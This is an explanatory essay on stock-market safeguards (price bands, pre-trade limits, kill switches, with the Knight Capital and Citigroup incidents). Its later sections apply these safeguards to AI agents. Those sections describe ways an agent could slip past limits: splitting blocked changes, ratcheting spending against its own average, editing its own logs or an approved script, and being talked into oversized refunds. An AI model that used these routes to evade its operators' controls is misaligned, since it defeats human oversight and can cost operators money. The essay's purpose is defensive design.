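The band starts from a reference price, which is the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. Two central data processors calculate it and publish the bands, which every trading venue must enforce. Under the current rules, as given in the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the processors change the reference price only if the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the existing price has been in place for at least 30 seconds. The first reference price of the day is the opening price, or the previous close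 if the share opens without a trade.

The width of the band depends on the share's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 and the more heavily traded funds. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else, including all leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily return of whatever they track.

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
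| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day the percentages double for Tier 1 and for Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or less.

A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $100 has a band from $95 to $105. If sellers lower their prices until the best ask is $95, the share enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Anyone may still buy at $95, but nobody may trade lower. If buyers take everything on offer at $95, or the sellers withdraw, trading carries on. If some of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, and trading stops on every venue.

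Trading in a share can also stall without the price reaching the edge of the band. If the best bid is $94 and the best ask is $97, the bid is outside the band and nobody can sell at that price. Under the rules, this is a straddle state, and the listing exchange may pause trading but doesn't have to.

After a pause, trading restarts with an auction. An order in the Federal Register (2017) describes NYSE Arca's version, and the other listing exchanges aligned theirs with it. The auction price is the one at which the most shares would change hands. If the pause began at the lower band of $95, the auction price can be anywhere from $90.25 (5% below $95) to $105. If the price would be lower than that, or if market orders to sell would go unfilled, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and moves the lower limit down another $4.75, to $85.50, leaving the upper limit unchanged. This repeats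 as often as necessary, so a share worth only $70 after bad news would take about 25 minutes to reopen.

### What a moving average lets through

Because the reference price is an average of recent trades, it follows the share down. Suppose a share falls at a steady pace, with trades spread evenly over time, and suppose for now that the processors update the average continuously. The average over the last five minutes then equals the price two and a half minutes ago. If the share loses *r* percent a minute, the price is about 2.5*r* percent below the average, and it reaches a 5% band only if

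2.5*r* ≥ 5, which means *r* ≥ 2.

Only a fall faster than about 2% a minute reaches the band. A share that drops $3 a minute from $100 hits it after about two minutes, at roughly $93.80. If the share drops $1 a minute instead, it is at $95 after five minutes, but by then the average is $97.50 and the lower band has moved down to about $92.60. After 20 minutes the share is at $80 and the band is near $78.40. The share would reach the band only after about 52 minutes, when it had lost more than half its value and $1 was a large enough fraction of the price.

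The real updating rule makes the band somewhat stricter. The published reference price can be almost 1% above the true average, so a slide of about 1.6% a minute could be enough to reach the band. Uneven trading can loosen it. The rule averages over trades rather than minutes, so if panic brings a burst of trading at low prices, those trades dominate the average and lower the band faster.

A band therefore blocks sudden jumps but can miss a steady fall. On 6 May 2010, a 5% band around an average of about $40 would have blocked every Accenture trade below about $38. But the E-mini lost nearly 5% over three and a half minutes that day before Stop Logic paused it, and a share falling steadily at that pace would have stayed inside its band.

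The designers wanted bands to stop mistaken trades and momentary gaps in liquidity but still let prices move on news, so the slide isn't necessarily a failure. When a share falls 1% a minute for half an hour, buyers have plenty of time to step in. But a band, like an index trigger, works the same way whether the price is moving because of real news or a faulty program.

### Fixed bands at night

The overnight bands work differently. They apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and US exchanges were due to begin trading in those hours on Sunday 6 December 2026. Overnight trading made up just 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), so the last five minutes would often contain no trades to average.

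The exchanges therefore set each band once, before the session, and leave it alone. As the SEC order explains, they start from two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., because companies often publish news after the close. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a share closed at $100 and fell to $92 in the evening on bad results, its overnight band would run from $73.60 to $120. (Cheap shares get a minimum width in dollars, and leveraged funds get wider bands.)

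A share that reaches its price band at night isn't paused automatically. The listing exchange may halt it if orders keep arriving outside the band, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the session.

Unlike a moving band, a fixed band stops a slow slide at $73.60 however long it takes, but it also blocks a justified move to $70. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), a report on the exchange's poll of its members, suggests that a few heavily traded shares might do better with a moving reference price even at night. When the exchanges propose a final version, they have to report on how the fixed band works.

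### How the bands have performed

Prices usually stay at the band only briefly. The SEC's 2019 order cites two analyses in which more than 90% of limit states ended in under five seconds. By the LULD Plan's count, shares and funds entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, and 10,763 pauses followed, or about 43 per trading day. Very few of the pauses were in large companies. The roughly 1,000 Tier 1 shares together had only about one pause every two or three days. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or more, which make up 41% of the securities covered.

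These counts show that the mechanism works as designed in ordinary conditions, but not whether it makes markets better, since nobody knows what would have happened in those five seconds without it. To judge that, the SEC relied on comparisons with the earlier halts. Shares with six or more cancelled trades in a day became less common under the bands, and SEC economists found less extreme short-lived volatility, although that result depended on the method.

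Another SEC staff paper found the reverse in Tier 2, where pauses and cancelled trades had increased. The SEC suspected that inaccurate reference prices were the cause. When a stock opened on quotes without a trade, the processors had been starting the day with an inaccurate reference price, so the band around it triggered pauses at the wrong levels. Pauses dropped significantly after the exchanges changed the starting reference price in 2016, which makes the SEC's explanation plausible. It also means that for three years, inaccurate reference prices caused many of the pauses.

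In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) examined Nasdaq order-book records for the single-stock pauses introduced after the Flash Crash. Pauses tended to break price trends and helped prices reflect new information. But volatility and spreads rose afterwards, and traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause, as in the magnet effect. A pause seems to protect people from trading at a very bad price but make the market more volatile when it ends.

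### 24 August 2015

The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower with prices already falling around the world. The bands set off 1,278 trading pauses. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, an average of more than three each. The rest were in ordinary shares and other securities. About 80% of the exchange-traded products had no pause.

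Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, separate safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of nearly half the securities the funds held, so arbitrageurs couldn't see what those holdings were worth or trade them to hedge. Markets Media quoted the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, as saying that some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. The delays had removed the prices that normally kept the funds steady, and the funds then hit their own price bands.

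That can't be the full explanation, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, and Nasdaq's shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading pauses in funds resulted from a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Pauses were more likely in funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 and less likely in funds whose shares traded often relative to the number outstanding.

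Much of the trouble came when trading restarted. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the bands had halted trading effectively but that the exchanges' reopening rules didn't fit together. ICI had reason to blame the rules because its members sell the funds, but others described the same problem. According to SIFMA's hearing summary, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, the head of the brokerage Convergex said that market makers, who normally quote prices to buy and sell, often stayed out of the reopening auctions. Without them, an auction could produce another poor price, and trading in the share or fund would soon halt again.

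At the time, other venues could resume trading after ten minutes if the listing exchange hadn't reopened the share. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) ended that. Other venues now have to wait for the listing exchange's auction, unless its systems have failed, and no venue may resume trading without a price band in place. The same reform introduced the widening auction limits. Trades in a reopening auction are final, since the exchange won't later review them as clearly erroneous.

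The timing of the bands also caused problems. In 2015 they were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and narrowed at 9:45. A group of large trading and investment firms later told the SEC that the narrowing had hindered the recovery that morning. More generally, over 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the five minutes after the bands narrowed. The 2019 order abolished the wider bands at the opening.

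By then the reformed reopening process had gone through a volatile February in 2018 without serious trouble. But the exchanges had not yet published an analysis of its effects, and there had been no morning like 24 August to test it.

### 3 June 2024: a fault in the bands

Price bands themselves failed on 3 June 2024. Doherty and Reinicke (2024) report that a glitch during a software update led the New York Stock Exchange to halt about 40 stocks by mistake, while screens showed trades at absurd prices. Berkshire Hathaway's A shares, which normally cost more than $600,000 each, appeared to have fallen by 99.97%.

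The exchange blamed faulty price bands from one of the central processors, according to CBS News' *NYSE glitch sends Berkshire Hathaway shares down nearly 100%*. The processor's operator traced the fault to a new software release at one data centre and fixed it by switching to a second centre that still ran the old version, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Berkshire closed the day up 0.6%. The exchange cancelled the trades made at the low prices, so the buyers lost their bargains (Pringle, 2024, *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway shares at a massive discount*).

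Bad band data explains the mistaken halts, but it is unclear from this evidence whether it alone caused the 99% price falls. A wrong band might permit a trade near zero, but a seller would normally have to sell to every higher bidder first. Joe Saluzzi, a trader whose comments Markets Media collected that day, made this objection and said the official explanation didn't add up.

The central processor allows a pause to reach every venue at once, an ability the stock exchanges lacked in 2010. But one faulty software release can also send the same wrong limits to all of them. The second data centre limited the damage because it had not yet received the update, which left a working version to switch to.

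### A band on what an agent may change

A similar band for an AI agent would limit how far it may move a quantity from its recent value. An agent that buys advertising could have a band on its daily spending, and one that sets prices in an online shop could have a band on each price. For an agent that maintains servers, the band might apply to the share of servers it has changed in the past hour. Because the check blocks only the action that goes too far and lets the agent continue with everything else, an operator can set a tighter limit than for a pause of all agents.

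The limit state is harder to apply to AI agents. Fifteen seconds are useful in a market because another trader can step in and buy at $95. When a shop's agent tries to cut a price by 60%, there is usually no second party whose response would show whether the cut makes sense. The agent may try again, or split the change into several smaller ones that each pass. After repeated attempts at the edge of the band, the system should therefore stop the agent and bring in a person, much as an unresolved limit state leads to a trading pause.

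A recent average is a sound reference when the agent has little influence over it. For example, the operator of an agent that buys components could block any purchase more than 10% above the average price that other buyers paid last week. The agent would have to change what many independent buyers pay to shift that average. But if most of the other buyers run the same model with the same fault, the prices they pay will drift together and the band will move with them.

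The agent's own history is a much weaker reference. Suppose an agent has been spending $1,000 a day, and a rule caps each day's spending at 20% above the average of the previous seven days. On the first day it may spend $1,200, which raises the average, so on the second it may spend about $1,234. If it always spends the maximum, it passes $2,000 on day 13 and reaches about $4,450 on day 30 without breaking the rule. An agent could do this without intending to cheat. If it was told to increase sales, it might find each day that a little more advertising sells a little more, and never have a reason to stop.

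One remedy, modeled on the overnight bands, is to add a reference that doesn't move. The operator could keep the 20% daily band to catch jumps and also stop spending from rising more than 50% above the last level a person approved. The agent above would then stop at $1,500, which it would otherwise pass on day 7. Legitimate growth beyond that limit would also need approval, and if approvals become a formality, the fixed reference will start to drift too, in larger steps.

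The fixed reference matters even more for servers. A limit of 2% of servers an hour gives engineers time to notice a bad change, but an agent that continues at that rate will have altered every server in 50 hours. The operator should also count how many servers differ from the last tested configuration, and stop the agent when that number gets too high.

A band works least well for permissions. An operator can count the systems an agent can access, but one administrator password may matter more than fifty ordinary permissions, so an average across them means little. It makes more sense to list the powerful permissions by name and require approval for each.

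Any of these bands also needs a trustworthy record of the recent value. If the agent can write to the log from which the system calculates its average spending, it can change its own limit, by mistake or on purpose. The record should come from somewhere the agent can't edit, such as the payment provider. If the record is missing, the safer default is the rule stock exchanges adopted after 2015, that trading does not resume without a band. That rule would not have helped in June 2024, when the bands were present but wrong. A second calculation from separate data might have helped, if the system had withheld any limit on which the two calculations disagreed.

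## Limits checked before each order

A pre-trade limit applies to one trader, unlike a price band, which applies to everyone who trades a share. Before each of the trader's orders reaches the exchange, software compares it with a few stored numbers, such as the largest size allowed, and either passes it on or rejects it.

In the US, brokers must run these tests, because only brokers may be members of a stock exchange and everyone else has to trade through a broker. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, without any tests. Traders called this naked access. The SEC banned it in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that explains the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares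 at $20. In two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### Price, size, exposure and duplicates

The rule requires a broker to reject orders with an implausible price or size, orders that would take the customer over a credit limit, and orders that look like accidental repeats. Each test can catch errors that the others miss. For example, someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 might swap the numbers and order 2 shares at $2,000. The order is still worth $4,000, so it would pass a limit on value but fail a comparison with the current share price.

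The credit limit applies to a customer's orders in total, and the broker has to count orders when they are entered, not when they trade. Otherwise, a fast program could far exceed its limit before the first trades were reported. The broker may count an order at less than its full value if a tested model shows that most such orders never trade. Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million and trades on five exchanges, each with its own count. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 on each exchange, but without a combined count it can't raise one limit when another is unused.

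Duplicate orders are the hardest to define. Some legitimate programs send the same order many times, so the SEC expects brokers to base this test on each customer's normal trading.

Europe's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires exchanges to run their own price, value and volume limits as well.

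### Who holds the limits

Rule 15c3-5 puts the tests under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's own staff may change the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the tests would be policing itself. The one exception is that a customer that is also a registered broker may take over some legal checks that depend on knowing the final client, but not the financial limits.

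In February 2026 the Dutch regulator AFM published a briefing by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority. If a firm gives clients direct electronic access to markets, ESMA tells it to run its own checks on every order, even if the client already runs some, and to let nobody else change the settings for those checks.

For a similar reason, it helps to run the test outside the trading program, since a test inside may share the program's faults. If the program has the wrong price for a share, a price test that uses the same number will find nothing wrong, and a loop that sends orders repeatedly may never reach the line of code that counts them. The ESMA briefing recommends building limits into the algorithm where possible, and these are useful as an extra layer, but an outside test still works when the program's own code is faulty.

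Requiring limits does not guarantee that a firm will choose good ones or apply them in the right place. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force in 2012 when Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block refuses an order and doesn't let the trader override it, while a soft block shows a warning but lets the trader proceed. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, set at lower thresholds. Under ESMA's definition, a block that a trader or trading desk can lift is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one.

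RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that a hard block has stopped, but only in exceptional cases and for one specific trade. Risk management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the decision moves to people who didn't write it.

Traders could also get round a limit by splitting a large order into small ones. ESMA expects firms to prevent this, and to apply limits to the original order, to each piece, and to the running total of the pieces. Splitting can cause losses even when nobody is trying to evade a limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an incident at Citigroup's London trading company in May 2018. A desk had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to transfer a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its limit of €20 million. Staff saw only the rejected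 purchase, split it in two, and entered the first 2 million shares into the closing auction with no price limit. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Four years later, the same company made a much larger mistake. The fullest account is the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets.

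On a bank holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of the position resulting from a client's request to sell futures on a world share index. The spreadsheet tool that could have built the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system directly. That system had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 companies' shares in 13 countries.

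The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which is what someone selling $58 million of shares would expect to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a warning box appeared with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, counted 65 hard blocks among them and classed the rest as soft. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing prices it produced only a message that the total could not be found. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first without reading all the messages.

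The hard blocks then cancelled every order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A second box, for final confirmation of the remaining 291 orders, showed their total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

The orders went to a separate execution system, which split them into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. While it was selling, its own controls suspended most of the orders.

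| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Never blocked or suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

Within five minutes of the start of the selling, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. At 9:07 the trader checked a different screen, which showed the desk's overall position. It should have shown holdings of about $1.1 billion, but it showed the desk $800 million short, and the short position was growing quickly. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

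The people monitoring the orders didn't stop them. The usual monitoring team was short-staffed and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warning box appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them, because it was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and phoning around to find the cause. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

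The FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. The supervisors had been warning the company about its trading controls since 2018. They also criticised it for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

### Was the person a safeguard?

The warning box was badly designed, and the FCA argued that a good one would have given the trader a reason to pause. But the trader also approved a second box that showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and bad design can't explain that. The system relied on the person who had made the mistake to catch it, moments after another field had seemed to confirm the right number.

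The same trader eventually found the error by looking at a screen that showed the results of the order. A prompt might work better if it made use of this difference. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. If the Citigroup system had asked the trader to type the basket's value in dollars and checked the answer against its own total, it would have compared $58 million with $444 billion. That check needs a working price feed, and the system should refuse the order when it doesn't have one.

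The case shows that a firm can't treat a confirmation as its last defence against a very large loss. One incident can't show how often confirmations fail, especially since regulators write notices about traders who click through warnings, and there is no public record of those who read one and cancel.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the company added one in London eleven days after the incident. The new limit was $4 billion, almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what was actually sold. A hard block has to allow the largest legitimate order, so it can't catch a mistake that enlarges a small order but keeps it under the limit. Citigroup narrowed that gap by cutting the limit for each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, and by extending to these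 orders a hard block on selling more than 95% of a share's average daily volume. The volume block adjusts to the size of the market for each share, and according to the FCA, it would also have cancelled the entire basket.

Limits can also go out of date. One control in the execution system suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, but it would have suspended more at 5%. A temporary increase should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

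### Testing an agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run outside software. A request to refund a customer might contain the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount. The counterpart of a pre-trade limit is a rule engine, an ordinary program that compares the contents of each request with fixed limits and either runs the tool or refuses.

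For a shop's refund agent, the operator might cap refunds at $200 each and $2,000 per day, allow only one refund per order number, and restrict payment to the card the customer originally used. The engine can apply these rules without AI. It should count a refund towards the daily total as soon as the agent requests it. Otherwise, 50 requests sent at once could all pass the check before any of them changes the total. If the agent hands work to five helper agents on different systems, the operator can either keep one shared count or give each helper a fifth of the limit, as a broker does with five exchanges.

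The model must not be able to change the limits, so they can't be in its instructions or in a file it can edit. An instruction not to refund more than $200 is only text that the model reads along with everything else, and a customer's message may lead it to make an exception.

The engine must also be the only way to reach the tool. If the agent can run commands on a computer that stores the password for the payment system, it can send a refund directly, and the engine will have no record of it. This is the same problem as naked access. Giving the password only to the engine fixes this and makes the engine a control point, like the broker's system or the E-mini's matching engine.

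### Brokerage accounts and cards for agents

Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage popular with small investors, opened its service to customers' own AI agents on 27 May. An agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. For purchases, the customer gives the agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. Customers can disconnect the agent or delete the card at any time.

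The separate account limits losses to the deposit if the agent can only buy shares with that money and sell them again. An agent given $2,000 can then lose at most $2,000, whatever it was told or tricked into doing. When its help page *Trading with your agent* was written, Robinhood allowed agents only this kind of trading. In May it said support for options, futures and cryptocurrencies was coming soon. Some of those contracts can lose more than the original investment, so the deposit may not limit the losses of an agent that trades them.

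Robinhood's approvals are soft blocks. At launch, customers could choose to approve each card purchase. A later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes trade approvals as on by default, but a customer can tell the agent to trade without asking. The help page also lists two separate tools, one that simulates an order and returns warnings and one that places the order. The warnings go to the agent first, so the customer depends on the agent to pass them on.

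Robinhood tells customers that it does not supervise or audit the agents they connect, and that an agent may be hard to stop in real time. This makes it more important that the limits are on Robinhood's side of the connection, where the agent can't change them. If an order goes to an exchange, Rule 15c3-5 also requires the broker that sends it there to check it, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

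These limits apply to money but not to information. Even if the customer deposits only $2,000, one of the tools lets the agent view all of their Robinhood accounts, and the company warns that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, rely heavily on the developer's approval. They typically ask before running a command or changing a file, and most offer to stop asking about commands of the same kind.

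Approval fatigue is the tendency to read prompts less carefully as they pile up. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Reading them properly takes 20 seconds each, or 33 minutes a day. The developer would see a harmful prompt about once every two working weeks, after more than five hours of reading. Few people would keep reading carefully, and the agent works faster if they don't.

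A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading. In this example, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who clicked without looking would approve 100%. To tell them apart, a company could occasionally insert a harmful request that its systems would never carry out, and count how many developers approve it. It could also check how long people take to answer, since nobody can read a 40-line script in one second.

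The option to stop asking also creates a problem when the agent can change what it has permission to run. A developer may permanently allow the agent to run the project's test script, which seems harmless. But if the agent can also edit that script, it can add any command and run it without asking. The system therefore has to limit what the script can do when it runs, for example by blocking access to the network and to files outside the project.

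Hard limits can also make the remaining prompts more useful. If fixed rules block actions that are never acceptable and allow those that can do little damage, the developer might see three prompts a day instead of 100. Each prompt should cover one action and state its effect ("delete 4,100 customer records"), since the command may be hard to interpret. For the most serious actions, the RTS 6 procedure for blocked orders is a better model than a prompt. Someone other than the person who gave the agent its task would have to approve the action, and the approval would apply only once.

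### Harm of an ordinary size

Pre-trade limits test the size and type of an action but not its purpose, which is their main weakness. They treat a $50 refund to a thief the same as one to a customer. They can also allow an agent to email a confidential file to the wrong person, because the message is of normal length, or to delete the only copy of a document, because it is a single file.

Markets have the same difficulty. Sarao's sell orders in 2010 were illegal because he intended to cancel them, and an order doesn't show that intention. The company that sold 75,000 E-minis that day meant to sell them, so a test for typing errors would not have flagged the sale. The SEC accepted this limitation. It requires brokers to test price, size and credit before an order goes out, but lets them look for fraud and manipulation afterwards, when they can examine a pattern of trades.

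A limit can cap a loss even when no one knows its cause. The refund agent described above can pay out at most $2,000 a day, so if a thief learns how to fool it and the shop notices after five days, the shop loses at most $10,000. The shop can decide beforehand whether it could afford that, without predicting how the thief will do it or knowing whether the model was deceived, faulty or pursuing some aim of its own.

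Persuasion also can't change a fixed limit. A thief may persuade a language model that a $900 refund is an emergency, but the rule engine only compares 900 with 200. An AI reviewer that judges the purpose of each action could catch some of the harmful $50 refunds that the rule engine allows. But the reviewer reads text that the thief may have written, so it could be fooled in the same way as the agent. It is safer to keep the fixed limits and let the reviewer refuse additional actions, but not approve any that the limits forbid.

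A cap is useful only to the extent that the unit it counts reflects the possible harm. A daily limit on refunds has a clear meaning because dollars add up, but a limit on the number of confidential files sent does not, because one file may be worth more than the next thousand together. To protect those files, the operator can restrict where the agent may send anything, for example to addresses inside the company. An agent that needs to write to strangers can't work under that rule, and limiting the number or length of its emails won't identify the one that contains confidential information.

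## Kill switches

A kill switch stops one participant and leaves the market open for everyone else. Unlike a trading halt, it requires whoever uses it to know which participant is at fault. But a mistaken stop interrupts one firm's business for a few minutes and hardly affects the rest of the market. A kill switch also covers a gap in pre-trade limits, which can pass thousands of orders that look normal individually and are harmful only together.

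### Waiting orders, new orders and positions

A kill switch cancels waiting orders because other traders can still accept them, and blocks new ones because a faulty program would otherwise replace the cancelled orders. Neither step changes what the firm has already bought or sold. For example, if a firm buys $10 million of shares and someone presses the switch before it sells $10 million of index futures as a hedge, the firm loses $100,000 for every 1% the shares fall. A person then has to decide whether to keep the shares, hedge them or sell them, and selling them all at once could push the price down further.

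The European Commission's RTS 6 also requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges they use. This requirement covers only cancellation. A separate article requires firms to have plans for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading and for managing the remaining orders and positions, and to test those plans every year.

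RTS 6 also requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm can only stop all its trading, and its managers will probably hesitate longer to do that than to stop one algorithm.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the rule, lets a firm with several trading systems use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. If staff had to log in to six systems one after another, one decision could still withdraw all the orders, but probably not immediately.

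### Who may press it

The trading firm is the first to act. RTS 6 requires the firm's compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who does. These staff don't depend on the trading desk's profits, so they should find it easier to stop a profitable program that is behaving strangely. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) expects the firm to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent.

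A broker that gives clients direct access to a market must be able to stop their orders too, and the exchange is the last backup. The EU's companion regulation for trading venues requires an exchange to be able to suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing firm or the regulator. The exchange must also be able to cancel a member's orders when the member cannot do so for technical reasons, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. It needs these powers because a firm's own switch may depend on the systems that have just failed.

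US exchanges offer similar tools. NYSE provides a kill switch for options. For shares, NYSE proposed in a 2020 SEC filing to let firms choose in advance whether, when they breach a limit, the exchange would notify them, block new orders, or cancel orders until it reinstates the firm. A trading firm could also let its clearing firm set limits and responses. The clearing firm guarantees the trades and loses money if the trader can't pay, so it has good reason to choose a strict setting.

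### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault that its staff could see within minutes but did not stop for 45 minutes. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

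Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares as they traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders regardless of how many shares had already traded.

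In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The code reused a flag that had once activated an older function called Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

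The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the faulty code in SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

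Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

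The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so the flag now activated it there too, which made the problem worse. The fault was in the old code, although going back to the previous version is a reasonable first move when a system fails just after an update. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whichever version was at fault.

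The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

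### Harm before the stop

The damage done before a stop takes effect has an upper bound that is easy to derive. Suppose a faulty system takes at most *r* actions a second and each does at most *h* of harm. After the first wrong action, it takes time *t*₁ for someone to notice, *t*₂ to decide to stop the system, and *t*₃ for the stop to take effect. The system can take at most *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) actions in that time. Some earlier actions may still be in flight, such as orders on their way to an exchange, and if these can do at most *F* of harm, the total harm *H* satisfies

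*H* ≤ *r* × *h* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *F*

Knight made about 4 million trades in 2,700 seconds, or roughly 1,480 a second. It lost an average of about $170,000 a second, or $115 per trade. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $10 million if trading had stopped after one minute, and about $51 million after five minutes. These estimates are rough because they rely on averages and because the final loss depended partly on what Knight got for the positions afterwards. The true figures would probably have been lower, since the failed repair had not yet spread the fault to more servers.

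Knight noticed the fault quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes looking for its cause. In the formula, that time belongs to *t*₂, because the staff were in effect waiting for a diagnosis before deciding whether to disconnect. A rule agreed beforehand can shorten that wait. Suppose disconnecting for ten minutes would cost a firm $500,000 in lost business, and finding out whether a fault is real takes five minutes. If the fault is real and loses money as fast as Knight's did, those five minutes cost $51 million. Disconnecting first is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1%.

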